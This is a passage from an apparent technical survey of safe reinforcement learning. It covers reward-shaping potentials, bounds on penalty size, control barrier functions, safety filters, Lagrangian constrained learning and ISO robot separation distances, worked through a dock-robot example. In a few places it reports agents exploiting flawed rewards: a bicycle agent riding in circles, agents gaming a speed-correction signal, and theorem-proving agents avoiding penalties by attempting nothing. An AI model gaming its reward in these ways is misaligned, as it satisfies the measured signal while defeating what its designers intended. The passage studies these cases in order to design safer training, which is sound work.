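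The penalty for entering a state and the later reward for leaving it cancel only if both use the same version of the score. Bahrpeyma warns that this cancellation can fail when agents learn from stored experience. If the program updates the score for the state the robot enters but not for the state it leaves, entering the strip subtracts 9 from the robot's reward and leaving adds back only 4, so a short visit has a net penalty of 5.4. Updating both scores restores the cancellation, although the agent's learning target still changes with every revision.

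Danger also depends on the robot's action, since braking and accelerating at the same spot carry different risks. Potentials can take the action into account, but *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian et al., 2020) explains that the agent must then add the potential back to its Q-values before choosing what to do. Without this correction, an agent trained with a danger score will favour the dangerous action. For example, if accelerating has a potential of −4, its learned Q-value comes out 4 points too high.

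Other extensions start with an arbitrary extra reward and try to keep it from changing the best policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Behboudian and colleagues that reduces the extra reward to zero by the end of training. Forbes and colleagues' own method continually corrects the extra reward, using the agent's value estimates, so that the best actions for the task remain the best. Both methods could use a danger score to guide learning, but they would also remove the lasting caution that a designer might want from the score.

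### Penalising steps in language-model training

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents with a penalty for harmful steps. The agents make several attempts at each task, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If the reward depends only on success, the agent learns nothing when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, because all the scores are equal.

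Li and Shi kept the reward for success and applied a penalty of λ to each action that broke a rule, using ordinary program code to check the rules. They also gave a small reward for actions that complied. Unlike the terms in potential-based shaping, the penalties did not cancel out over an episode, so they changed the objective.

One test of such a penalty used TerminalBench, in which agents carry out computer tasks by typing real commands inside an isolated system. The rules covered destructive commands, such as deleting directories or dropping a database. Over five training runs of a small model, agents trained with the penalty averaged 0.66 violations per task, compared with 3.71 for agents rewarded only for success. Success rates were similar, at 9.7% and 12.2% respectively. The penalised agents took about 13 productive actions per task instead of 4, so they became more careful about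 which commands they used without doing less.

Since both groups failed most tasks, the experiment doesn't show whether a capable agent would keep its success rate under such a penalty. The results also need independent replication. The study is a preprint, and a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the two researchers' direction. One of them, Li, works at Pine AI, a company that offers agents of this kind.

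A penalty without a reward for success made agents passive. When Li and Shi trained a larger model to prove theorems and penalised only invalid steps, its success rate fell to about zero in all three runs. The agent could avoid every penalty by attempting nothing, as the walkers did by standing still. In a simulated airline help desk, general rules such as "confirm before calling" had a similar effect even when the agent was also rewarded for success, because it stopped making calls that could break the rules.

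Li and Shi also tested credit for partial progress, which they call a "potential". Unlike with the potential of Ng and colleagues, the agent keeps this credit. If the agent had to give it back by the end, the credit would add the same total to every attempt from the same starting state, at least without discounting, so it couldn't break a tie between failed attempts. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives up the guarantee for a related reason. If only the goal earns reward and the final potential is zero, all runs that miss the goal have the same return.

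The credit helped only when some attempts got further than others. In theorem proving, the smaller model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 rounds of training with the credit and 7.0 without it, although both versions eventually solved everything. In software repair, the credit was for the share of hidden tests that passed, but none of 156 attempts passed any tests, so it would have given the agent nothing to learn from. Li and Shi recommend checking a few attempts for differences in progress before training.

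A penalty for a harm can't teach an agent to avoid it if no attempt in a group comes near that harm. Penalizing an earlier, more common mistake can still teach the agent to avoid the harm, so Li and Shi favour penalties for bad moves that agents already make often.

Teaching an agent to check first can be harder, because the agent may never try checking. In another of Li and Shi's tasks, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its instructions included the rule. Every method that relied on reward alone failed completely, but with a single demonstration added to the training, the agent succeeded on every new example.

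## How large must the penalty be, and how early must it start?

Even a penalty that changes the agent's objective can be too small to matter. It deters an agent only if it outweighs what the agent stands to gain by taking the risk:

penalty > gain from the risky action ÷ discounted increase in the chance of harm

Suppose a shortcut along the edge of the dock saves the robot time worth 2 points and raises its chance of falling by 1 percentage point. If the fall would happen immediately, the penalty for falling must be more than 200 points to deter the robot from taking the shortcut. If the fall would happen 100 steps later, the penalty must be more than 546 points, because a discount factor of γ = 0.99 reduces a loss that far off to 37% of its size.

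### A bound for worlds without chance

Thomas and colleagues calculate a penalty that is always large enough when every action has a certain outcome. In their setup, an agent that enters a harmful state stays there and loses C at every step from then on. Its ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and harm always follows within H steps of an irrecoverable state. If

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

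then every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe one, provided the agent acts optimally afterwards.

The proof compares the best result of an unsafe action with the worst result of a safe one. At best, the unsafe action brings r_max for H steps and then −C forever, which is worth

(r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ) ÷ (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can avoid harm forever, so it receives at least r_min at every step, which is worth at least r_min ÷ (1 − γ) in total. Requiring the first amount to be smaller than the second gives the bound on C.

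For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound gives:

| Steps until harm (H) | C must exceed | Same penalty as a single payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 per step | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 per step | 173 |
| 500 | 151 per step | 15,100 |

Discounting makes an agent give less weight to distant harm. A robot that drives too far from its charger might pass the point of no return 500 steps before its battery dies. At that distance, the loss counts for 0.7% of its full size, so the penalty has to be about 140 times as large as for harm ten steps away.

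The dock robot's rewards range from −0.1 to 10. By this bound, a single penalty of 1,000 for falling is enough if the robot falls within 67 steps. A smaller penalty would probably be enough, because the bound assumes the robot could earn 10 at every step, when it earns that only for delivering a parcel.

### Short-sighted agents need larger penalties

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result in *Safe Value Functions*, also for deterministic environments. If there is a limit to how long failure can take once it becomes unavoidable, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe. Raising the penalty further doesn't change the best policy, because an agent that never fails never incurs the penalty.

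The penalty in Thomas and colleagues' proof grows exponentially with the time to failure divided by the agent's time horizon. That horizon is about 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 10 steps at γ = 0.9. For harm 100 steps away, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the bound on the penalty from 1.7 to about 37,600.

The length of a step matters for the same reason. If an engineer makes the robot decide twice as often and leaves γ at 0.99, harm that was 100 steps away is now 200 steps away, and the bound rises from 1.7 to 6.5.

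Massiani and colleagues' guarantee is for engineers who want no failures, but a penalty is a poor tool for setting any other level of risk. In their example, an agent can stay put and earn nothing, or take a reward of 1 and then fail. With their discount factor, the two choices are equally good when the penalty is 10. Below 10 the agent always takes the reward, and above 10 it never does. An engineer who would accept the agent taking the reward one time in ten can't get that by adjusting the penalty, because at 10 the agent has no reason to prefer any particular frequency.

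They also warn that the theory ignores the difficulty of learning. A very large penalty can discourage exploration and cause numerical problems, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

### Simulated robots learning not to fall

Thomas and colleagues built their bound into a learning program called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization. The program learns several models of how a robot moves and uses them to predict ten steps ahead from states the robot has visited. It calculates C from the highest and lowest rewards recorded so far.

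They tested the program on four simulated robots: a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid. The robots earned reward for moving forward and lost a little for effort. A run ended when a robot fell over or, in the cheetah's case, its head touched the ground. The researchers removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the task reward wouldn't already discourage falls.

Averaged over five training runs, the program's returns were similar to or higher than those of four other safe-learning methods, and it fell far fewer times. One of the four was Recovery RL, which hands control to a separate recovery policy when it predicts danger. None of the four used a model to look ahead, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty rather than from looking ahead. A better test is the comparison with the model-based program that Thomas and colleagues started from,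 which has no penalty. That program learned about as quickly but fell more often. When Thomas and colleagues set C by hand, larger values led to fewer falls and slower progress on the task.

The researchers' proof doesn't fully cover the program they tested. To be safe despite errors in its models, the agent must plan for the worst outcome that any of them predicts. The researchers used the average prediction instead because planning for the worst worked less well, probably by making the agent too cautious to explore. It is also unclear from the returns whether the robots slowed down, since a robot can get a higher return by moving faster or by staying upright longer.

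### When even safe actions carry some risk

When outcomes involve chance, even a relatively safe action can end in harm, so the penalty affects the choice between two actions only through their difference in risk. If one route has a 9% chance of a fall and another has 10%, a penalty of 1,000 lowers the second route's expected score by only 10 points more than the first's.

Thomas and colleagues sketch how to extend their bound to this case. They call an action irrecoverable if the chance of harm is at least p however well the agent acts afterwards, and they assume that harm then comes within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for the penalty requires qγᴴ to be greater than p. But they note that q can't exceed p, so the condition can't be met and the formula gives no valid penalty. To work, the extension would need a clear gap between the risks of safe and unsafe actions.

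*The Oversight Game* (2025) assumes such a gap. In its model, an agent and its human overseer incur costs c_ask for asking and c_over for overseeing. If every unsafe policy has a violation probability of at least η, the best policy is safe when the penalty exceeds

(c_ask + c_over) ÷ ((1 − γ)η)

With costs that add up to 0.2 per step and γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed 2,000 if η is 1%, and 20,000 if η is 0.1%. Engineers would rarely know η in advance. If some unsafe policies are very slightly unsafe, the required penalty has no useful upper limit.

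### Letting the agent set its own penalty

An agent can also estimate the penalty while it learns. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study tasks without discounting in which every run ends either at a goal or in a harmful state. Their *Minmax penalty* is

(r_max − r_min) × diameter ÷ controllability

The diameter is the longest average run time under any policy that eventually finishes. The controllability is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of a safe ending. It is at most 1, and it falls as the world becomes noisier and the agent's actions matter less. If the dock robot's trips can last 200 steps and its controllability is 1, its Minmax penalty is 10.1 × 200, or 2,020.

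Taken literally, the definition of controllability gives zero whenever two policies are equally safe, as when the robot has two safe routes to the van, so it needs to exclude such pairs. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also go too far in claiming that any smaller penalty leads to unsafe behaviour whatever the task. A robot that can either deliver a parcel for 10 points or fall for 0 will deliver it even if falling carries no penalty.

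In practice, the agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state, and uses the difference as the penalty each time it enters a harmful state. It doesn't calculate the diameter or the controllability. The penalty can therefore grow with each accident. Suppose the highest value is 10 and the penalty is 50. Once the robot learns that a certain state always ends in a fall, it values that state at about −50, so the next penalty is about 10 − (−50) = 60. The penalty keeps growing until the robot stops visiting such states.

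Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tried this in a small grid world, where an agent had to walk around a wall to a goal without stepping into lava. Random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's choices. Small penalties set by hand produced policies that ended in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when the researchers made the agent's moves more random.

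In a harder test, a simulated robot drove to a goal among obstacles, and any collision ended the run. Adding the learned penalty to a standard learning method greatly reduced collisions. Robots trained with two methods designed to limit accidents still collided fairly often, even with the limit set to zero. However, the robots with the learned penalty earned less reward, and the researchers describe their policies as very risk-averse. The method also penalizes all harms equally, so breaking a vase gets the same penalty as hitting a baby. The researchers suggest giving different harms different weights.

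*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the same rule as an addition to any reinforcement learning method, with no new settings to tune. However, the penalty is only as accurate as the agent's value estimates, which are poor early in training.

### Rare accidents make learning noisy

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider a car that is learning to overtake. A drive without an accident scores between −1 and 1, and a drive with an accident scores −r. If accidents have probability p, they lower the average score by pr. If pr is tiny, the car may score higher on average by overtaking recklessly. To keep the chance of an accident below one in a billion, r has to be much more than a billion. A penalty that large is hard to learn from if the agent rarely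 incurs it.

The variance of the score is then roughly pr². Even if r is only a billion, the standard deviation is about 32,000, while the scores of drives without accidents differ by at most 2. The car would also need a billion drives, on average, to have one accident. Learning programs often reduce noise by subtracting a baseline from each score, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this wouldn't help, because the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. They instead leave safety to a conventional planner with hard limits, and use learning only for choices such as the desired speed and which cars to let pass.

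This argument applies to agents that learn from the scores of whole drives. An agent with a good model can simulate an accident without having one. A danger signal can also reduce the noise by replacing a rare, large penalty with a frequent, small one. Suppose the dock robot has a 0.1% chance of falling each time it drives along the edge, and the penalty for a fall is 1,000 points. It loses 1 point per trip on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. If the engineer instead deducts 1 point for every trip along the edge, the average loss is the same and the noise disappears. To do this, the engineer needs a reasonable estimate of the chance of a fall.

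In *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) address a related problem in training a policy, where the aims of safety and efficiency can conflict. Their program calculates a separate update for each aim and combines the two in a way that reduces the conflict. They report near-zero safety violations in simulated multi-lane traffic. This result is encouraging for training, but it is weak evidence about accidents as rare as one in a billion.

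### Starting early enough to stop

Even a huge penalty cannot prevent a fall if it starts only after the robot can no longer recover. It can at most make the robot delay the fall.

A robot moving at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a constant rate a, needs v ÷ a seconds and v² ÷ (2a) metres to stop. Suppose the dock robot now has better brakes, which slow it by 2.5 metres per second every second. From 5 metres per second, it needs 2 seconds and 5 metres to stop. If it chooses an action every 0.2 seconds, stopping takes ten steps.

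A signal that covers only the next five steps comes too late. The robot travels 3.75 metres in its first five steps of braking from 5 metres per second. A program that simulates the robot braking and checks for a fall within five steps therefore gives no warning until the edge is 3.75 metres away. The robot then brakes at once but still goes over the edge at 2.5 metres per second.

If the program assumes the robot keeps driving at full speed, five steps cover exactly 5 metres, so the warning comes just in time. A delay of one step uses up a metre, and the robot goes over the edge at 2.2 metres per second.

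The penalty can be small in this case. For harm ten steps away and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound was only 0.11 per step, so looking far enough ahead is the harder requirement. Thomas and colleagues found that ten imagined steps worked slightly better than five for their robots. However, prediction errors compound as the agent looks further ahead. Designers of learned danger signals face a similar choice. In intrinsic fear, for example, the "fear radius" sets how many steps before a catastrophe a state starts to count as dangerous.

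### The braking rule

Turning the stopping formula around gives the highest speed from which the robot can still stop within a distance d:

v = √(2ad)

| Distance to the edge | 10 m | 5 m | 2 m | 1 m | 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest speed with full braking (2.5 m/s²) | 7.1 m/s | 5.0 m/s | 3.2 m/s | 2.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
| Highest speed with half braking (1.25 m/s²) | 5.0 m/s | 3.5 m/s | 2.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 1.1 m/s |

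The faster the robot moves, the earlier the penalty must start. A warning zone 5 metres wide is enough at 5 metres per second, but at 10 metres per second the robot would need 20 metres.

A penalty that starts only when the robot exceeds its full-braking limit comes too late for an agent that doesn't look ahead, because the fall is already unavoidable. Engineers should therefore assume weaker braking than the robot has. If they assume half braking, a robot moving at 5 metres per second starts to slow 10 metres from the edge, and covers that distance in 4 seconds instead of the 3 it would take with full braking. It can then still stop in time if a wet floor halves the power of its brakes, whereas a robot that started braking 5 metres from the edge would go over at 3.5 metres per second.

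In *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*, Yang (2026) uses the braking rule to calculate a reference speed for simulated agents, and also plans with half of the available deceleration. Training reinforces each action according to how much closer it brings the agent's speed to the reference. In one task, agents flew through gaps in a series of barriers by thrusting up or down, and the reference speed fell to zero at the height of each gap's centre. In moderate wind, Yang's agents were an average of 0.166 units from the edge of the gap at their closest, where 0.2 would be perfect. Agents trained on an ordinary reward that included a collision penalty averaged 0.112.

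Results were more mixed for a simulated lunar lander, whose reference speed at touchdown was 0.8 metres per second. Without wind, Yang's landers touched down at a median of 0.65 metres per second, compared with 0.98 for landers trained on the usual reward. With wind, the landers trained on the usual reward touched down more softly, at 0.56 metres per second compared with 0.74 for Yang's. In about half of the failures of Yang's method in wind, the lander ran out of time before it reached the ground.

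Yang also trained agents with a standard learning program that treated the same signal as an ordinary reward and added it up over the whole run. Those agents flew much closer to the barriers, with an average clearance of 0.053, and almost never landed the lunar craft. This may be because an agent is rewarded for correcting its speed but not penalized when the reference moves away from it, so it can gain by needing more corrections. The bicycle agent that rode in circles exploited a similar flaw in its reward. A caution penalty based on the braking rule could avoid this problem by subtracting reward for excess speed at every step, instead of rewarding the agent for reducing it.

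## Should caution be a penalty or a hard limit on speed?

An engineer who knows the highest safe speed at each distance can enforce it without a penalty, by putting a program between the agent and the motors that blocks any faster command. Roboticists have tried both penalties and hard limits, with rules they set by hand, and found faults in each.

### Forces that push a robot away from obstacles

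Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, treated the robot's goal as an attracting force and every obstacle as a repelling one. The robot moves in the direction of the combined force. This method is known as an *artificial potential field*, because each force is the slope of a potential, like the slope of a hill. An obstacle's potential is zero beyond a chosen range ρ₀, and within that range it grows without limit as the distance ρ shrinks:

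U = ½K(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)²

K sets the strength of the repulsion. Khatib noted that the right range depends on the robot's speed and how quickly it can decelerate. The calculation was fast enough for a robot arm to avoid moving obstacles it detected with a camera.

A robot in a potential field follows the slope at its current position, whereas an agent trained with a shaping potential adds up rewards over a whole trip. The robot can therefore get stuck wherever the forces balance. Suppose a long stack of pallets stands between the dock robot and its van, which is 4 metres behind the front of the stack. The attraction equals the distance to the van in metres, K is 1 and the range is 1 metre. The forces cancel when the robot is about 49 centimetres from the pallets, and it stays there permanently, which an observer might mistake for caution.

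Khatib acknowledged these *local minima* and left the choice of route to a separate planner. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* describes potentials that have no local minima, even in a cluttered space, if the robot knows its surroundings.

Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, found further faults when they tested a 125-kilogram robot called CARMEL. The robot may turn away from a doorway because the repulsions from the two sides add up. It can also swing from side to side next to a wall. In a narrow corridor, a bump in one wall set off swings that ended in a collision. Koren and Borenstein had entered the obstacles into the robot's map by hand, so noisy sensors weren't the cause.

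Koren and Borenstein's analysis shows that swings are more likely if the robot is fast or heavy, if it reacts late, or if the repulsion is stronger. With CARMEL's settings, doubling the repulsion relative to the attraction means a corridor has to be 26% wider for the robot to stay stable. Koren and Borenstein abandoned the method and argued that other researchers had missed the problem because they used simulations or very slow robots.

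### A limit on how fast the distance can shrink

A *control barrier function* h measures how safe a state is. It is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, so on the dock h can be the distance to the edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain how to keep a robot on the safe side by limiting how fast h falls. In the simplest version, the rule is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

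For the dock robot, this limits its approach speed to α times its distance from the edge. If α is 0.5 per second, it can approach at up to 5 metres per second from 10 metres away and up to 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. After t seconds, a robot that started at distance d₀ is still at least d₀e^(−αt) from the edge, so it never gets there. An older rule from the 1940s requires only that h not fall at the boundary itself. A robot that could stop instantly could satisfy that rule by driving at full speed all the way to the edge.

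A *safety filter* enforces the limit by replacing any command from the agent that breaks it with the closest command that doesn't. Suppose the robot is 1 metre from the edge and tries to move at 2 metres per second towards it and 2 metres per second along it. The filter cuts the speed towards the edge to 0.5 metres per second and leaves the speed along it unchanged. A penalty on speed squared would slow the robot in both directions. The filter therefore delays the robot less, but it doesn't protect a robot that skids sideways while driving fast along the edge.

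Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, proved that engineers can turn a potential field into a barrier function if its repulsion grows without limit at the obstacle. The reverse isn't always possible. Li and Sun (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Artificial Potential Fields*, similarly use the field's attraction to guide the robot and its repulsion as a barrier.

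Singletary and colleagues also compared the methods in a simulation with two obstacles. The potential field worked with a range of 1 metre or 0.25 metres, but the robot got stuck at 0.5 metres and oscillated at 0.1. With a barrier filter, the robot reached the goal at every α they tried. They then flew a real quadrotor towards a doorway 0.7 metres wide. It got through with an untuned barrier filter but failed with a potential field they had tuned carefully in simulation.

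However, the filter doesn't plan a route. When a large wall blocked the way, the quadrotor stopped in front of it. The dock robot would also stop at the pallets if its only plan was to drive straight at the van.

### When haste becomes more valuable

A penalty can produce exactly the same speeds as a barrier. With a penalty of kv²/d² per second and a time cost of c per second, the best speed on the way to the edge is

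v = d√(c/k)

as the formula for the price of one metre showed. This matches the barrier's limit when α = √(c/k). With c = 1 and k = 4, both robots approach at half their distance per second, and nobody watching could tell them apart.

Now suppose the company makes time 100 times more valuable, perhaps by adding a bonus for fast deliveries, and nobody changes the penalty or the limit:

| Robot | Speed 1 metre from the edge, c = 1 | Same place, c = 100 | Braking needed there, c = 100 |
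|---|---|---|---|
| with the penalty | 0.5 m/s | 5 m/s | 25 m/s² |
| with the limit | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m/s² |

The penalised robot becomes ten times faster, while the limited robot's speed stays the same. The last column follows because a robot whose speed is always α times its distance has to brake at α² times that distance. Even the better brakes from the stopping example can slow a robot by only 2.5 metres per second each second, a tenth of what the penalised robot would need. If the penalised robot planned for its real brakes, it would slow down enough to stop, but it would lose most of the margin the penalty was meant to provide.

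The same problem affects agents that choose between whole policies. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy that earns a reward of 90 and has a safety cost of 12 with one that earns 70 and has a cost of 5. If the cost must not exceed 8, only the second policy qualifies. A penalty selects the second policy only if λ is more than 20/7, or about 2.9. If all rewards become ten times larger, λ must be more than about 29, but the limit of 8 still selects the second policy.

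It can be right for a robot to take more risk when more is at stake. If the dock robot is carrying a defibrillator to someone whose heart has stopped, saving a few seconds may be worth the risk of damaging the robot. A fixed speed limit rules out that trade. A penalty allows it, but the robot will make the trade well only if k reflects how bad the harm is. Engineers often adjust k until the robot's speed looks sensible, and a value chosen that way may be badly wrong once c changes.

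### Robots that work beside people

The edge of a dock stays where it is, but a person can walk towards a robot. Industrial robots often deal with this through *speed and separation monitoring*. The robot has to slow down or stop if someone comes closer than the *protective separation distance*. ISO (2016), the international standards body, published guidance on this in a technical specification, *ISO/TS 15066*. The distance is the sum of six terms:

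S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second. With plausible values for the other terms, the distances in metres are:

| Term | What it covers | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | the person's movement until the arm has stopped | 0.80 | 0.48 |
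| S_r | the arm's movement before it starts to brake | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| S_s | the arm's movement while it brakes | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| C | how far someone can reach in before the sensors detect them | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Z_d | error in the person's measured position | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Z_r | error in the arm's position | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | | 1.40 | 0.88 |

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives 0.1 millimetres as a typical error for the arm's position, so the table shows it as zero. The person's movement makes up more than half of the distance in both columns, so halving the arm's speed reduces the total by only 37%.

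Another 0.1 seconds of reaction time at the higher speed would add 26 centimetres to the distance the robot must keep from people. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that engineers have to use the worst-case processing time and allow for hardware faults. A robot whose learned vision system is usually fast but occasionally slow would have to stay as far from people as one whose system is always slow.

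ISO (2025) incorporated most of the 2016 specification's requirements into the second edition of *ISO 10218-2*, its standard for robot installations. The new edition has a clause on speed and separation monitoring and a *normative* (required for compliance) annex on the separation distance. It no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application. For example, an arm that handles hot metal bolts poses a different risk from one that handles boxes of tissues. CEN adopted the text as a European standard, *EN ISO 10218-2* (2025). ISO's catalogue still lists the 2016 specification as current, so engineers may come across both documents. *ISO 10218-2* covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it doesn't apply to delivery robots on a pavement.

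### A penalty that adjusts itself

*Constrained reinforcement learning* lies between a fixed penalty and a hard limit. The engineer sets a budget for the expected safety cost, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest reward within that budget. The common *Lagrangian* method still subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, but it changes λ after each round of training:

new λ = old λ + η × (cost − budget)

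Here η is the size of the adjustment. The penalty weight λ rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under budget, but never below zero.

In the example of the two textbook policies, suppose λ starts at zero, η is 0.1, and the agent always switches at once to the policy with the better score. It begins with the risky policy, whose cost of 12 is 4 over the budget, so λ rises by 0.4 per round. After eight rounds λ is 3.2, and the agent switches to the safer policy. Its cost is 3 under the budget, so λ falls by 0.3 per round until the risky policy scores better again. In the long run the agent uses the risky policy in about three rounds out of seven. Its average cost is then exactly the budget of 8, although it goes over budget every time it uses the risky policy.

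If all rewards become ten times larger, λ rises to about 29 without an engineer adjusting it. This fixes the main weakness of a fixed penalty, but the adjustment is slow. The agent spends its first 72 rounds over budget, instead of its first eight. That may be acceptable when the budget limits something like battery use, which can average out over time. If it limits falls from the dock, the robot has to fall before λ rises in response.

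*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a Lagrangian method to train models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. It avoids a fixed penalty because the result depends too much on a hand-chosen weight and a high enough reward can outweigh a cost that is over budget. But reward and safety still compete during training, as *FAITH* (2026) points out, so progress on one can undo progress on the other.

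### Penalties and filters in the same test

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, compared all of these approaches on two simulated tasks in which no agent could follow the path exactly and stay safe. In one, a vehicle had to follow a winding path that swung 2.5 metres to each side, but it was only safe within 1.8 metres of the centre. In the other, a quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling.

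The researchers trained each method ten times and tested every trained agent on 1,000 runs. Their own method is a safety filter with a *backup controller*, an emergency manoeuvre that brings the robot back to a safe place. The filter permits an action only if the backup would still work afterwards. In this table, the error is the typical distance from the path:

| Method | Vehicle: safe runs | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe runs | Quadrotor: error |
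|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Conventional barrier filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Filter with a hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Filter with a learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

Surprisingly, the high penalty was far safer than the Lagrangian method and kept closer to the path than the conventional barrier filter did. Its worst violation on the quadrotor task was 4 millimetres. But it is hard to know how high a penalty has to be, and the low penalty kept the vehicle safe in fewer than one run in fifty. Constrained policy optimization, another method with a cost budget, was safe in 64.2% of vehicle runs and 70.0% of quadrotor runs.

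The filter with a learned backup performed best overall, but Yun and colleagues designed it themselves and tested it only in simulation, where it had the advantage of an exact model of how the robot moved.

When the filter was switched off after training, the quadrotor broke the ceiling limit on every run, so the agent had learned to rely on the filter instead of being cautious itself. When an agent was trained without the filter and given it afterwards, every run was safe, but the tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger than when the agent trained with it. Training an agent with the filter it will use therefore helps, as long as the filter stays on.

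*Learning When to Act* (2026) also found that a hard limit was safer than a Lagrangian penalty. Its agents chose how long to keep to one action before checking their sensors again. Agents with the Lagrangian penalty chose intervals that were 21% to 52% shorter, so they committed to less at a time, but their violation rate on a simulated quadrotor was still 35.4% at the best point in training and 59.35% at the end. A hard override prevented all violations by blocking every action that would have caused one.

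### What a hard limit needs

A hard limit needs a known boundary. The dock robot can measure its distance to the edge, but there is no physical distance between a shopping agent and a mistaken order. A penalty can use a vague warning, such as a floor that looks wet, to slow the robot a little. A hard limit based on the same warning can only block an action or allow it, so it will sometimes stop the robot unnecessarily and sometimes fail to stop it when it should.

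The limit also has to account for how quickly the robot can change speed. Singletary and colleagues tested a barrier that ignored inertia on a simulated robot that couldn't change speed instantly. The robot stayed safe with α at 0.5 or 1, but not at 2. The dock robot with the better brakes can follow the limit at α = 0.5 from 10 metres away. At α = 2, following the limit anywhere beyond 63 centimetres from the edge would take more braking than the robot has.

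Engineers can partly compensate for an imperfect model. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed robot stays within a region slightly larger than the original safe one, so an engineer could, for example, draw the boundary half a metre back from the real edge. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) extends the method to robots whose model is uncertain.

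Sometimes no available action satisfies the limit. Suppose the dock robot comes round a corner at 5 metres per second and finds the edge 8 metres away. At α = 0.5 its limit is 4 metres per second, and it can't lose 1 metre per second instantly. It could still stop within 5 metres, but the filter has no permitted command to send. A penalty avoids this problem because it still ranks the available actions and can put the hardest braking first.

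Ames and colleagues describe a solution that builds the barrier from a backup manoeuvre. For the dock robot, the backup is full braking, and h becomes the distance that would be left once the robot had stopped:

h = d − v²/(2a)

At the corner, h is 8 − 5, or 3 metres. While the robot brakes fully, h stays the same, so full braking is always permitted as long as h starts positive. Keeping h above zero gives the same maximum speeds as the braking rule. The backup has to suit the situation, though, because stopping is a good backup beside an edge but a bad one in the middle of a road.

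A backup that works from more states leaves the agent more freedom. Yun and colleagues trained theirs to move as quickly as possible to a small safe region where a simple controller takes over. They only had to prove that controller safe, because the filter simulates the rest of the backup each time and checks whether it works. From states close to the ceiling, the learned backup could recover the quadrotor 69.3% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the hand-designed one. The guarantee depends on an accurate simulation and on the robot starting somewhere it can recover from.

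The ideal filter would block only actions that lead to states from which harm can't be avoided. Engineers can find those states by working backwards from the harm, a method called *reachability analysis*. But the usual calculation divides the possible states into a grid, which has a trillion cells if there are 100 values for each of six quantities, such as position and speed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) puts the practical limit at about six dimensions. For simulated robots with more than 40 measurements, it uses a learned estimate of which states are safe. The resulting filter made violations during training much less frequent but had no formal guarantee.

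Recovery RL, which hands control to a separate recovery policy when it predicts danger, also relies on a learned estimate of danger. The task reward, however large, can't override this switch. But the reward can still lead the agent towards situations where the estimate is wrong, because the agent will tend to find mistakes that permit high-reward actions.

Engineers can also combine a soft objective with a hard limit. In Ames and colleagues' design for adaptive cruise control, the driver's chosen speed is a soft target, and the time gap to the car in front is a hard limit. A two-second gap limits the car's speed in metres per second to half its distance in metres from the car ahead, the same rule as for the dock robot at α = 0.5. If the two conflict, the car gives up the chosen speed. Engineers could add a caution penalty to such a design to make the car leave more room in the rain, and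 the two-second limit would still apply if someone later increased the reward for speed.

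## How can an agent learn to sense that harm is near?

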